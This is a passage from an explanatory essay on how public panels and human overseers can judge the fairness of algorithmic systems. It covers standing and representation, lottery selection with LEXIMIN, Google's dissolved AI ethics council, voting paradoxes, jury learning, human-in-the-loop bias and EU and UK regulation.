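Lagerspetz points out that people once used the same reasoning to defend the power of the rich. In Swedish and Finnish local elections before the twentieth century, voters had between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid. The theory was that decisions affected those who paid more tax more. Angell and Huseby reply that having more money at stake does not mean having a stronger interest. A billionaire who could lose a large investment may have less at stake than a poor community that could lose a place central to its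 way of life.

That is a good answer to the Swedish system, but a panel's organisers cannot use it to set the weights. Lagerspetz adds, following the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, that people hold votes partly because they disagree about whom a decision affects and how badly. Amsterdam thought its algorithm would spare applicants needless investigations, while its Participation Council thought processing so many applicants' data was itself an intrusion. They would have had to settle that dispute before agreeing on any weights.

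Goodin and Ana Tanasoca suggested giving everyone the same total voting power and letting them use more of it where they have more at stake. A standing panel could easily do this, for instance by giving each member ten votes to spread over the year's proposals. Angell and Huseby reject the idea. One clear drawback is that a member badly affected by many proposals has to spread her votes thinly.

Lagerspetz defends the more modest principle that people who are significantly affected by a decision have a right to be heard. That might mean consultation, an appeal or a reconsideration of the decision, but not necessarily an equal vote. This principle is easier to apply because nobody has to calculate weights, but people can be heard without changing the decision, as when Amsterdam heard its Participation Council and continued anyway.

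### People who cannot attend

About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, as Baum notes, and most public panels exclude them. *Defining the demos* argues that only agents can take part in democratic decisions, and that not everyone with interests is an agent. It proposes protecting people who are not agents by limiting what the decision-makers may do. Under this proposal, a panel on chatbots would have no seats for small children but could not approve a design that endangered them.

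Baum discusses using proxies, who try to express the values an absent person would hold. Lagerspetz does not count this as participation unless the absent people can authorise their representatives, though he accepts that it may improve the decision. Proxies also have interests of their own. A parent might want a chatbot to report a teenager's private conversations, and the teenager might disagree. Organisers should therefore ask people directly whenever they can. The Pittsburgh food charity's researchers let pantry staff speak for the pantries' clients, although most clients could presumably have spoken for themselves.

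Tännsjö claims in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation* that we cannot affect people who live several generations after us, and that leaving them out therefore does not breach the all-affected principle. A common argument for views like this is that our choices change who will be born, so the people who do exist later would not have been better off if we had chosen differently. Baum, however, thinks that ignoring future generations risks an extreme injustice.

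Most panels face an easier version of this problem. Nearly everyone who will apply for welfare in the next five years is already alive, but they don't know yet that they will need it. A city can recruit people who recently lost their jobs, since they probably resemble future applicants, and can ask again once the system has been running for a year.

Baum also considers giving standing to animals and to AI systems. An AI can be copied easily, so if each copy had a vote, the copies could outvote everyone else. But he thinks refusing them votes for that reason alone might also be unjust if they deserved standing as much as people do.

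### Appointment, open calls and interest groups

An organisation that appoints a panel can choose people for their knowledge, as the West Midlands committee did when it recruited more statisticians. It can also choose people who are unlikely to embarrass it, and outsiders will struggle to tell which it has done.

An open call, in which people select themselves, is cheap to run and attracts people who care about the subject, including some the organisers would never have thought of. But the keenest participants may have unusual views. Baum's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. A vocal minority taught it to use obscenities, although many other people did not want this. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* considers people who manipulate such a process deliberately.

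Interest groups can send representatives who have negotiating experience and time to read the papers. Lagerspetz notes that many organisations outside politics already give seats to such groups. This works well for people who belong to a strong organisation, such as a trade union. Someone who applies for welfare once, for three months, probably doesn't belong to a claimants' group, and the leaders of such a group may not want what she wants.

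### How a balanced lottery works

A lottery prevents organisers from hand-picking a panel, but people still choose whether to volunteer. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) explains that organisers usually invite thousands of people at random. Typically only 2–5% respond, and the organisers draw the panel from these volunteers. Some groups, such as graduates, volunteer more often than others, so organisers set quotas to make the panel resemble the population.

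The quotas conflict with another attraction of a lottery, that everyone has an equal chance. In an invented example, 200 people volunteer for 40 seats.

| | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 35% | 65% |
| Volunteers | 140 | 60 |
| Expected seats if all volunteers have an equal chance (20%) | 28 | 12 |
| Seats if the panel matches the population | 14 | 26 |
| A volunteer's chance if the panel matches | 10% | 43% |

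The unequal chances in the bottom row are easy to defend because graduates were more likely to volunteer. Before anyone replied to the invitation, an average graduate and an average non-graduate had the same chance of ending up on the panel.

The choice of software also matters when a panel has to meet several quotas at once. Suppose ten people volunteer for a two-person panel that needs one graduate and one non-graduate, as well as one older and one younger person. The volunteers are six older graduates, two younger graduates, one older non-graduate and one younger non-graduate. The only panels that meet the quotas pair an older graduate with the younger non-graduate, or a younger graduate with the older non-graduate. A program designed only to meet the quotas could choose the second pairing every time, so the six older graduates would never serve.

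Flanigan and colleagues' program, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Here it would choose a panel with an older graduate three-quarters of the time. Each of the eight graduates would then have a 12.5% chance, and any other split would give some of them less. The non-graduates would still have much higher chances, 75% and 25%, because the quotas require it.

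The researchers compared LEXIMIN with an older program on data from ten real panels. In nine of them, the older program gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. The panel with the most volunteers had 1,727 for 110 seats, so an equal chance for everyone would have been 6.4%. The older program gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. The people who lost out under the older program tended to have several traits that were common among the volunteers. By June 2021, one British organisation had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels.

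Volunteers may reasonably distrust a program they cannot check. For a panel in Michigan, the organisers turned LEXIMIN's output into a list of 1,000 possible panels and drew three digits live to choose one. A volunteer on 47 of the panels could see that her chance of being chosen was 4.7%. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan et al., 2021) proves how close such a lottery can come to the fairest possible chances.

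No method of drawing names can include people who ignored the invitation, and quotas balance only the traits that organisers think of. If one resident in twenty receives welfare, a random panel of 40 with no quota for recipients will include none about one time in eight. The city could reserve ten seats for recipients, but the panel would no longer match the population. The city would be claiming that recipients have more at stake, and it should defend the extra seats on that basis.

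### Google's advisory council

In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI, including facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) lists eight members, mostly academics and policy experts. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Another, Dyan Gibbens, ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry.

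Google employees organised a protest, mainly against James. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019), they wrote a letter objecting to her views on transgender people and immigrants, among others, and calling for "representatives from vulnerable communities at the center of decision-making". Nearly 2,500 employees eventually signed it (Common Dreams, 2019). One council member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

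James (2019), in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, rejected descriptions of her as a bigot. In 1961, when she was 12, she had helped integrate an all-white school, where white pupils stuck pins in her. She had hoped to test her thinking against people who disagreed with her, and thought her invitation showed that Google wanted to treat a wide range of views fairly.

Both sides wanted inclusion, James for people with different political opinions and the protesters for people whom AI was most likely to harm. A council could have had both, but Google's announcement gave no rule for allocating seats, so neither side had one to appeal to. Google chose eight people and described them as experts, so employees understandably saw each appointment as an endorsement. According to one internal message, James did not deserve a "Google-legitimized platform".

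A lottery would have avoided this difficulty, because being chosen at random is not an honour. A large enough sample of Americans would have included people who shared James's politics and people who feared them. It would probably have included few people who understood machine learning, so Google would have needed to find that expertise elsewhere.

### Asking people and watching them

Measurement can change the result even when everyone agrees on who has standing. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. She would tell a self-driving car to save energy, but a car that copied her own driving would speed. One could argue that either method reveals what she really values. A designer who chooses the method with the better result is making the kind of ethical choice that consulting her was supposed to avoid.

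Baum cites a review of studies that measured how much less people value future gains and losses than present ones. The estimated discount rates ranged from −6%, which means valuing the future more than the present, to infinity, which means not valuing it at all. Some of the variation came from what people were judging, but much of it seemed to come from how the studies measured their preferences.

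Some theorists propose using the values people would hold after thinking carefully. Baum doubts that this always helps, since moral philosophers think carefully and sometimes reach alarming conclusions, such as David Benatar's view that it is wrong to have children. A more practical solution is to measure people's values in two ways, show them where the results differ and let them choose, as the researchers did in Pittsburgh.

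### How 82 votes can hide nine objections

Suppose a panel of 100 votes on whether a chatbot's answer is fair. Ten members belong to the minority that the answer is about.

| | Approve | Object |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minority members | 1 | 9 |
| 90 other members | 81 | 9 |
| Whole panel | 82 | 18 |

The answer passes by 82 to 18, although nine out of ten minority members object. Anyone who sees only the total will think that opposition is mild. Even a list of the objections might not reveal the pattern, because half of them come from outside the minority. Publishing the votes by group would reveal it with almost no extra effort.

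Organisers could also change the rule. The answer would fail if they required a majority in each group. The group-aware score from Anthropic's public exercise multiplies the groups' approval rates, so the answer would score 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, compared with 0.67 if both groups had approved at the overall rate of 82%. Balanced approval, the test for political answers, would also show the gap.

The case for such rules is strongest when an answer or a system can harm only the minority, because most of the other 90 members have little reason to look for faults. But every minority would like a veto, including those that benefit from an unfair arrangement. Landlords could use one to keep an algorithm that screens tenants too harshly. Baum notes that the US Senate protects small states by giving every state two seats, which gives their residents more representation per person. A veto also favours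 the system already in place. A milder rule would let a minority send a proposal back once, with reasons, before the whole panel votes again.

Organisers have to decide which groups to count, and members of a group may disagree. If a panel has only ten minority members, two of them changing their minds could move the group's approval from 10% to 30%. Organisers who plan to rely on a group's approval rate should make the minority's share of the panel larger than its share of the population.

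### Juries of predicted people

The data used to train AI systems can hide minorities in the same way. To teach a program to recognise toxic comments, developers usually pay several people to label each comment and keep the majority's label. Gordon, Patel and colleagues point out in *Jury Learning* (2022) that the program then learns the opinion of the largest group without anyone having decided that it should.

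Their alternative predicts how each individual labeller would rate a new comment. A moderator specifies a jury, for example six men and six women divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The software picks labellers who fit, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result. It can also show the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

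The researchers asked 18 online community moderators to design juries. Compared with the labellers in a large existing dataset, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. The juries changed the program's decision on 14% of comments. The average error in predicting an individual juror's rating was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

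The 14% shows that the jury's composition affects decisions, but not that the new decisions were better. Jury learning is an advance because it makes the choice of labellers visible, but the moderator still makes that choice and could try different juries until one agreed with him. The predicted jurors also cannot hear an argument, change their minds or object to the question.

In 2023 Google researchers released DICES, a dataset that keeps many people's safety ratings of the same chatbot conversations separate and records the raters' age, gender and ethnicity. Developers can use it to check whether an average conceals a group's objections. The 2026 study of political answers suggests that conflict between groups is sometimes avoidable, since both sides mildly approved of at least one kind of answer on every issue. Developers using jury learning choose whose judgement of an existing comment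 should prevail, whereas a chatbot can write a better answer.

The short lists of criteria from OpenAI's public survey showed that the problem still exists. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods tend to combine different people's values, often implicitly.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

A panel can also reach a verdict that contradicts its own findings. Suppose nine members agree that a welfare algorithm is unfair if it wrongly flags honest migrants much more often than other honest applicants and nothing justifies the gap.

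| | Is there a large gap? | Is it unjustified? | Is the algorithm unfair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three members | Yes | No | No |
| Three members | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes (6–3)** | **Yes (6–3)** | **No (6–3)** |

Although every member is consistent, the panel contradicts itself by concluding that there is a large gap and no justification for it, but that the algorithm is fair. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can always avoid such contradictions if it treats all members alike, treats all questions alike and gives an answer whatever the members think.

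The panel could vote only on the two premises and derive the verdict from them. It would then call the algorithm unfair and could tell the city why, but six of the nine members would disagree with the verdict. Or it could vote only on the verdict, which respects what members think overall. The city would then learn that the algorithm had passed, but not that most members believed there was a large gap.

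The choice also affects which mistakes the panel makes. Suppose each member has a 70% chance of being right about each premise, independently of the other premise and the other members. If the algorithm is unfair, a member gets both premises right only 49% of the time. A panel of nine that votes on the verdict will then recognise the unfairness about 48% of the time, while one that votes on the premises will recognise it about 81% of the time. If there is a large but justified gap, a panel that votes on the premises will wrongly condemn the algorithm about 9% of the time, compared with 2% for one that votes on the verdict. A city that worries more about missing an unfair system than about rejecting a fair one should ask for votes on the premises.

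### Extra votes for experts

Belgium once gave citizens with higher education two additional votes, and some people would still give experts more weight on a panel. There is a good mathematical argument for this on questions of fact. If members make mistakes independently and each has their own probability p of being right, the most accurate rule weights each vote by log(p/(1−p)). Someone who is right 80% of the time should have about 3.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time.

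For factual questions, an organiser can estimate p, the probability that a person answers correctly, by testing people on cases with known answers. No such test exists for the question of how many people a city may wrongly investigate to recover overpaid benefits. A statistician who studies error rates knows much more than most people about how often errors occur, but her training does not establish how many are acceptable. Experts also tend to share a background, so their mistakes may not be independent.

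Defenders of expertise can reply that panel members who misunderstand the facts may vote against their own values. Someone who confuses the false positive rate with the false discovery rate might approve a system that does what she fears. This is a strong reason to give panels good explanations and independent advisers, but a weak reason to give the advisers more votes.

The welfare panel could ask statisticians whether there is a large gap, since that is mostly a factual question. If they found one, and the three members who had doubted it accepted the finding, those three would join the three who already thought the algorithm unfair. The panel would then condemn it by six votes to three, and the contradiction would disappear. The panel should still decide for itself whether the gap is justified. Even calling a gap "large" involves some judgement, so the panel should decide what counts as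 large before it sees the figures.

### Abhorrent values

A lottery will sometimes select people with abhorrent views. If 5% of the population wants an algorithm to harm migrants, a panel of 40 will have about two such members. They cannot win a vote alone, but they decide the result if the other 38 are evenly split.

Baum sets out the case for excluding some people's values. Some democracies take the vote away from convicted criminals, and an AI that learned from enough cruel people might do horrific things. The argument against exclusion is that somebody would have to define who is unfit. Baum notes that ideas of madness have changed dramatically over time, so today's definitions may be wrong too. An organisation that could remove members for their values would also be tempted to remove its critics.

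It may be possible to discount some preferences without excluding the people who hold them. Lagerspetz discusses "nosy" preferences, such as a religious fundamentalist's distress at the thought that his neighbours may be gay. If this distress does not count as a harm to him, it gives him no claim to a say in their lives, but he would keep his vote on everything else. Organisers would still have to judge which preferences are nosy, and people disagree about that too.

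The legal limits on a panel are a better protection than screening its members. Two hostile members cannot vote away a law against discrimination, so the city has less reason to examine anyone's opinions before seating them. Hostile members may also raise a fair point about something else.

This still places a burden on members, mainly those whom such people despise. A migrant may have to spend a weekend explaining to a stranger why she deserves equal treatment. Talking sometimes helps people on opposite sides understand one another better, as James thought, but organisers cannot demand it of those with the most to lose from it. Organisers could let members submit evidence in writing, meet in separate groups first or speak through an advocate.

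## What power a panel has

Even a well-chosen panel may have no effect on the system it judges. In the earlier cases, the judges' authority ranged from none to the power to write the rule themselves.

| Case | Who judged | At what stage | With what authority | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare checks, Amsterdam | Benefit recipients and advocates | Design | Advice | Some inputs removed |
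| Policing, West Midlands | Standing committee, mostly experts | Design and use | Advice | Some tools altered, one shelved |
| Credit | Members of the public | Experiment | None | No lender's model |
| Food donations, Pittsburgh | Staff, donors, volunteers, recipients | Design | Votes set the rule | New rule, apparently since replaced |
| Chatbot principles, Anthropic | 1,002 US adults | Before training | Votes chose the principles | An experimental model |
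| Chatbot rules, OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Revision of existing rules | Advice | Some wording |
| Political answers | Americans on opposing sides | After release | None | No known change |

Sherry Arnstein had advised the US housing department on citizen participation. Her 1969 article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* ranks forms of participation by how far a group can change the outcome, on eight rungs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Four levels are enough to describe panels. An organisation can inform a panel of its plans, consult it while remaining free to ignore its views, share the decision with it (for example, by letting it settle part of the question), or give it a veto. Arnstein counted a veto as a form of delegated power, near the top of the ladder.

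Amsterdam's Participation Council, the West Midlands committee and OpenAI's survey participants were all consulted. The food charity shared its decision with participants, whose votes determined the ranking of recipients. Anthropic also shared its decision, within limits that its researchers had set. Nobody had a veto. The credit and political studies do not belong on the ladder, because no organisation had promised to act on the answers. Amsterdam's elected councillors were arguably on a lower rung than the welfare recipients, because one councillor felt that officials were only informing them.

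The ladder leaves out which decisions a panel can influence. A panel that can veto only the fairness measure cannot stop a city from profiling welfare applicants. Amsterdam's advisory council had no veto, but it could advise on the whole project. A higher rung is also not always better, because voters can remove a city councillor who blocks a useful system but cannot remove a panel member. A sensible compromise would be to require elected politicians to vote publicly on a plan if the panel objects to it. In Amsterdam, this would have brought the vote forward from 2024 to 2022.

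### Advice that nobody has to follow

Consultation can do harm if it makes a bad system look approved. Mona Sloane and her co-authors criticised this as "participation-washing" in their 2020 paper *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They point out that people already do a lot of unacknowledged work for machine learning, such as labelling data. A company that invites a community to a workshop may similarly be taking its members' time and knowledge without giving them any power in return.

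A panel's advice can influence a decision even if the panel has no veto. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, cites evidence from several fields that public participation, when done well, can improve a project or lead to the rejection of one that the community does not want. Participation also adds a layer of scrutiny between the public and the people who decide. Officials may change a plan because they expect criticism. Amsterdam's alderman, for example, said that other parties would rightly have attacked him over a biased pilot.

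Advice works best when somebody has to answer it in public. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, contains only recommendations, but the government has two months to respond to them. The Joint Committee, whose members come from both houses, can also question witnesses and require people to submit documents, while the West Midlands committee cannot demand information from anyone.

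The government must answer the Joint Committee, but it does not have to do what the committee recommends. The committee's main demand is for an AI bill. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026), ministers announced in July 2024 that they would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but had not introduced a bill more than two years later.

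A panel's advice also has to compete with deadlines. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 software practitioners and found that fairness often came second to a model's performance, delivery dates and missing features. If no specific person has to respond to a panel's recommendation, developers will probably give it the same low priority.

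An organisation can partly rebut the charge of participation-washing by stating in advance what would make it stop the project. Amsterdam's alderman had such a condition, that the city must be certain it could prevent unintended discrimination, and he kept to it. The Participation Council had no say in setting that condition, but a panel could help to set one.

### Individual overseers pass on bias

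Lawmakers more often rely on a human in the loop. Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. They tend to defer to a program's advice and are bad at telling when it is wrong. The policies therefore give governments a false sense of security and make it easier to avoid responsibility for a faulty system. Green wants agencies to justify whole systems to the public.

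Two experiments published in 2025 tested whether overseers catch discrimination. In one, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to make lending and hiring decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as readily as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair AI, but their own prejudices still influenced those choices. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness.

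In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people screen job applicants with the help of simulated AI models. People working alone, or with a model that had no racial preference, chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the model favoured one group, the people using it favoured that group too in up to 90% of cases. These overseers added little discrimination of their own but passed on the model's, while the European professionals seem to have added some of their own and passed on some of the model's.

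A reviewer who only occasionally disagrees with a program does little to make its outcomes fairer. Suppose a hiring program recommends 60% of men and 40% of equally qualified women, and a reviewer follows it nine times in ten and otherwise tosses a coin. Men then succeed 59% of the time and women 41%, so the gap shrinks only from 20 points to 18. To halve the gap, the reviewer would have to ignore half of the program's recommendations, and the employer might then see little reason to use the program.

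Overseers may also get worse at their job over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automated systems wears away the critical thinking that oversight requires. Their main concern is AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, but a caseworker who reads a risk score before every file could have the same problem.

A panel avoids several of these failings. It looks at totals, which can reveal a gap that no single case would show. Its members have no queue of applicants, and they do not use the system every day. Members from outside the organisation also have less reason to put its interests first.

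But a panel that trusts the figures it receives is in much the same position as a caseworker who trusts a score. Panel members may also find it hard to imagine what could go wrong. At AlgoSoc's workshop, participants played developers, overseers and affected people. All the groups struggled to anticipate the harm the systems would do, and one participant said it had been much easier to tell a story about the benefits. Each group also felt powerless and assumed that the others had more control. This was a role-playing exercise, but a real panel, a software supplier and a city department could each wait for one of the others to object.

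The Joint Committee concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful human involvement. It wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to form their own view. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Most of the judges in the earlier cases could form a view but not act on it, so they would fail his test.

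Panels and individual overseers could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between the people around a system as well as on the one person checking its output. For instance, caseworkers could send a panel a record of every flag they overturn, with their reasons. The panel would learn what wrongful flags look like, and the caseworkers would have somewhere to report patterns they cannot correct themselves.

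### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act gives individual overseers a secure role but gives panels almost none. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

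Article 27 comes closer to what a panel does, because it requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and businesses that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The assessment must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what the organisation will do if that harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The organisation must report the results to a regulator.

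Article 27 does not require organisations to consult affected people. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but do not create duties, suggests that organisations could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate. European data protection law goes slightly further by requiring an organisation that has to assess a risky use of personal data to seek the views of the people concerned, or their representatives, "where appropriate". In practice, the organisation makes the first judgement about when that is.

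*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets organisations reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment when they assess fundamental rights. It also requires the EU's AI Office to produce a template for a questionnaire, including through an automated tool. This will reduce duplicated work, but an official who can complete most of the assessment with a form has less reason to talk to welfare applicants.

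The amendment also postponed both articles from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include credit scoring and decisions about welfare. Article 14 will apply to high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because technical standards were late. European Parliament Research reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026.

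A Dutch city that wanted to use a system like Smart Check after December 2027 would probably need an Article 27 assessment, as would a European bank with an AI credit model. The most ambitious public consultations have been about general-purpose chatbots, which would not usually need an assessment because answering questions is not in itself a listed high-risk use.

### A British regulator with a veto

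The Joint Committee would give more power to a regulator. Rijo describes a proposed law under which systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. The regulator could also take systems off the market. The power to refuse approval is a veto, which no panel had in any of the earlier cases. A panel could still influence the decision by giving evidence, and its objections would carry more weight if the regulator had to address them.

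The committee also found that people often do not know that an AI system has affected them. These people cannot volunteer for a panel on the system or complain to one. The committee wants organisations to disclose when they use systems with significant effects and to explain what the systems are for. It also found that large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their products, which are often badly placed to spot the risks. A panel set up by a local council would have the same difficulty, because it could question the council's staff without finding anyone who knew how the model worked.

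### Representatives modelled on patients

The most detailed recent plan for giving affected people a regular role comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation. In *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program*, Lenhart (2026) proposes that US agencies recruit "decision subjects", the people about whom AI systems make decisions. Her model is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. During the AIDS epidemic, patients demanded a say in the design of drug trials. The FDA began formally involving them in 1988, and the first patient representative joined one of its advisory committees by 1993. The FDA now has more than 200 patient representatives.

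Agencies would recruit representatives through community groups and public services. For hiring software, they might go to job centres and libraries to find people who had dealt with such systems, or who belonged to groups that employers have historically discriminated against. For education software, they might recruit students, parents and teachers, particularly from poorer school districts.

Training would teach representatives how the agency works and why their views matter, and would let them practise taking part as equals in discussions with academics and industry experts. The agency would also explain the representatives' role to those experts. The training addresses a fear among community representatives in the West Midlands that they would not be able to follow a technical discussion.

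The FDA makes its representatives temporary government employees and covers their travel and lost salary. Lenhart would use the same kind of appointment. But an unemployed person who spends a day judging hiring software has no salary to replace, so a flat fee would be fairer. The agency would also have to make sure the fee did not reduce welfare recipients' benefits.

Representatives would advise on acceptable error rates, which measures matter most, what counts as an AI incident, how people can contest a decision, and what organisations must disclose. They would start with the agency that handles much of the federal government's purchasing and the one that helps write technical standards. Neither they nor the patients who advise the FDA could veto the final decision.

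On Arnstein's ladder, this is consultation, but it comes at a useful time because a government buyer can still refuse to sign the contract. A supplier that changes its product to win the contract may also sell the improved version to private firms. Standards matter for a similar reason. In the EU, regulators presume that a high-risk system that follows the official standards meets the corresponding legal requirements, so the people who write the standards may settle questions of fairness before any panel meets.

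The proposal is harder to carry out than the FDA's programme because decision subjects have less to gain from the risk than patients do. A patient who accepts a risky drug hopes to benefit from it herself, whereas an honest welfare applicant bears the risk of a wrongful investigation while most of the benefit goes to the city. An applicant who is asked how much risk she would tolerate could therefore reasonably answer "none".

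In response to the worry that a few people cannot represent a whole community, Lenhart argues that patient representatives often take part in online groups and can pass on what others have experienced. This is plausible for people who have lived with an illness for years, but job applicants may never learn that a program rejected them, let alone meet the others it rejected. A survey of applicants would help their representatives speak for more than themselves.

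The FDA's experience gives some reasons for caution. Patients found it hard to raise issues that affected more than one drug, and conflict-of-interest rules made it hard to work with both the FDA and drug companies. Some patients said they did not know whether they had influenced any decision. Lenhart sensibly wants every pilot to include an evaluation of the representatives' effect on decisions. Her sample legislation would require agencies to seek decision subjects' views but would not require them to reply, and adding that duty would take very little extra work.

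### What a panel costs

Lenhart writes that the practice needs "minimal additional oversight and support", but also that public engagement takes time and money. The second statement is more realistic, though the cost need not be large. If Amsterdam had paid 15 people €150 a day for six days, the fees would have come to €13,500, less than 3% of what it spent on Smart Check. Good explanations would have added to the cost. In the latest credit study, each participant spent about 95 minutes with a researcher, which would take about 24 hours of a specialist's time for 15 people.

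Unpaid panels are cheaper, but they favour people who can afford to attend. The West Midlands committee relied on volunteers and struggled to diversify its membership. A city with dozens of algorithms could not convene a full panel for each one. It could reserve full panels for systems that can take away someone's money or liberty, and let a smaller group check the rest.

### Access to confidential systems

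A panel also needs information that an organisation may want to hide, sometimes for good reason. A supplier may fear that competitors will copy its model, and the police may fear that publishing every input would help people avoid detection. Individual records are private, and even totals can identify someone if a group has only three members.

A panel could still see error rates for reasonably large groups. Members could sign confidentiality agreements for the more sensitive material and publish their conclusions without revealing it. An independent analyst could run tests on the records and give the panel only the totals. This would be safer than the arrangement in Amsterdam, where the city's own staff ran the journalists' tests. The best time to secure access is before a purchase, when the buyer can make it a condition of the contract.

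An organisation cannot compare error rates by ethnicity if it has no data on ethnicity, and privacy law restricts collecting it. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows organisations that use high-risk systems, and not only the developers, to process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Organisations will therefore find it harder to refuse an EU panel's request for such a comparison on legal grounds.

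### Judging a system again

A panel's approval applies to the version of the system it saw. Amsterdam's model wrongly flagged too many non-Dutch applicants in one test, then too many Dutch applicants after developers reweighted the data and used the model on new applications. Article 27 requires organisations to update their assessment when the information in it is out of date, but lets them decide when that has happened.

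Before a system goes into use, a panel could agree on which changes would require another review, such as new training data, a different threshold or a new purpose. A police tool that was first used to offer help and is later used to guide searches needs to be judged again, even if its code hasn't changed.

Conditions based on error rates need more care. Suppose a city promises to recall its panel whenever the false positive shares of two groups differ by five percentage points or more. If the true share is 10% in both groups and the city checks 200 applicants from each group every month, it would recall the panel by chance about once every nine months. With 2,000 applicants from each group, this would almost never happen. A city with few applicants should therefore combine several months of results before deciding whether to recall its panel.

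AI companies release new chatbots so often that no panel could review each one from scratch. The companies could put the same questions to each new model and ask a panel to judge only the answers that had changed substantially. For systems that change less often, a simpler rule is to let approval expire after a year or two, so that the organisation has to ask again to keep using the system.
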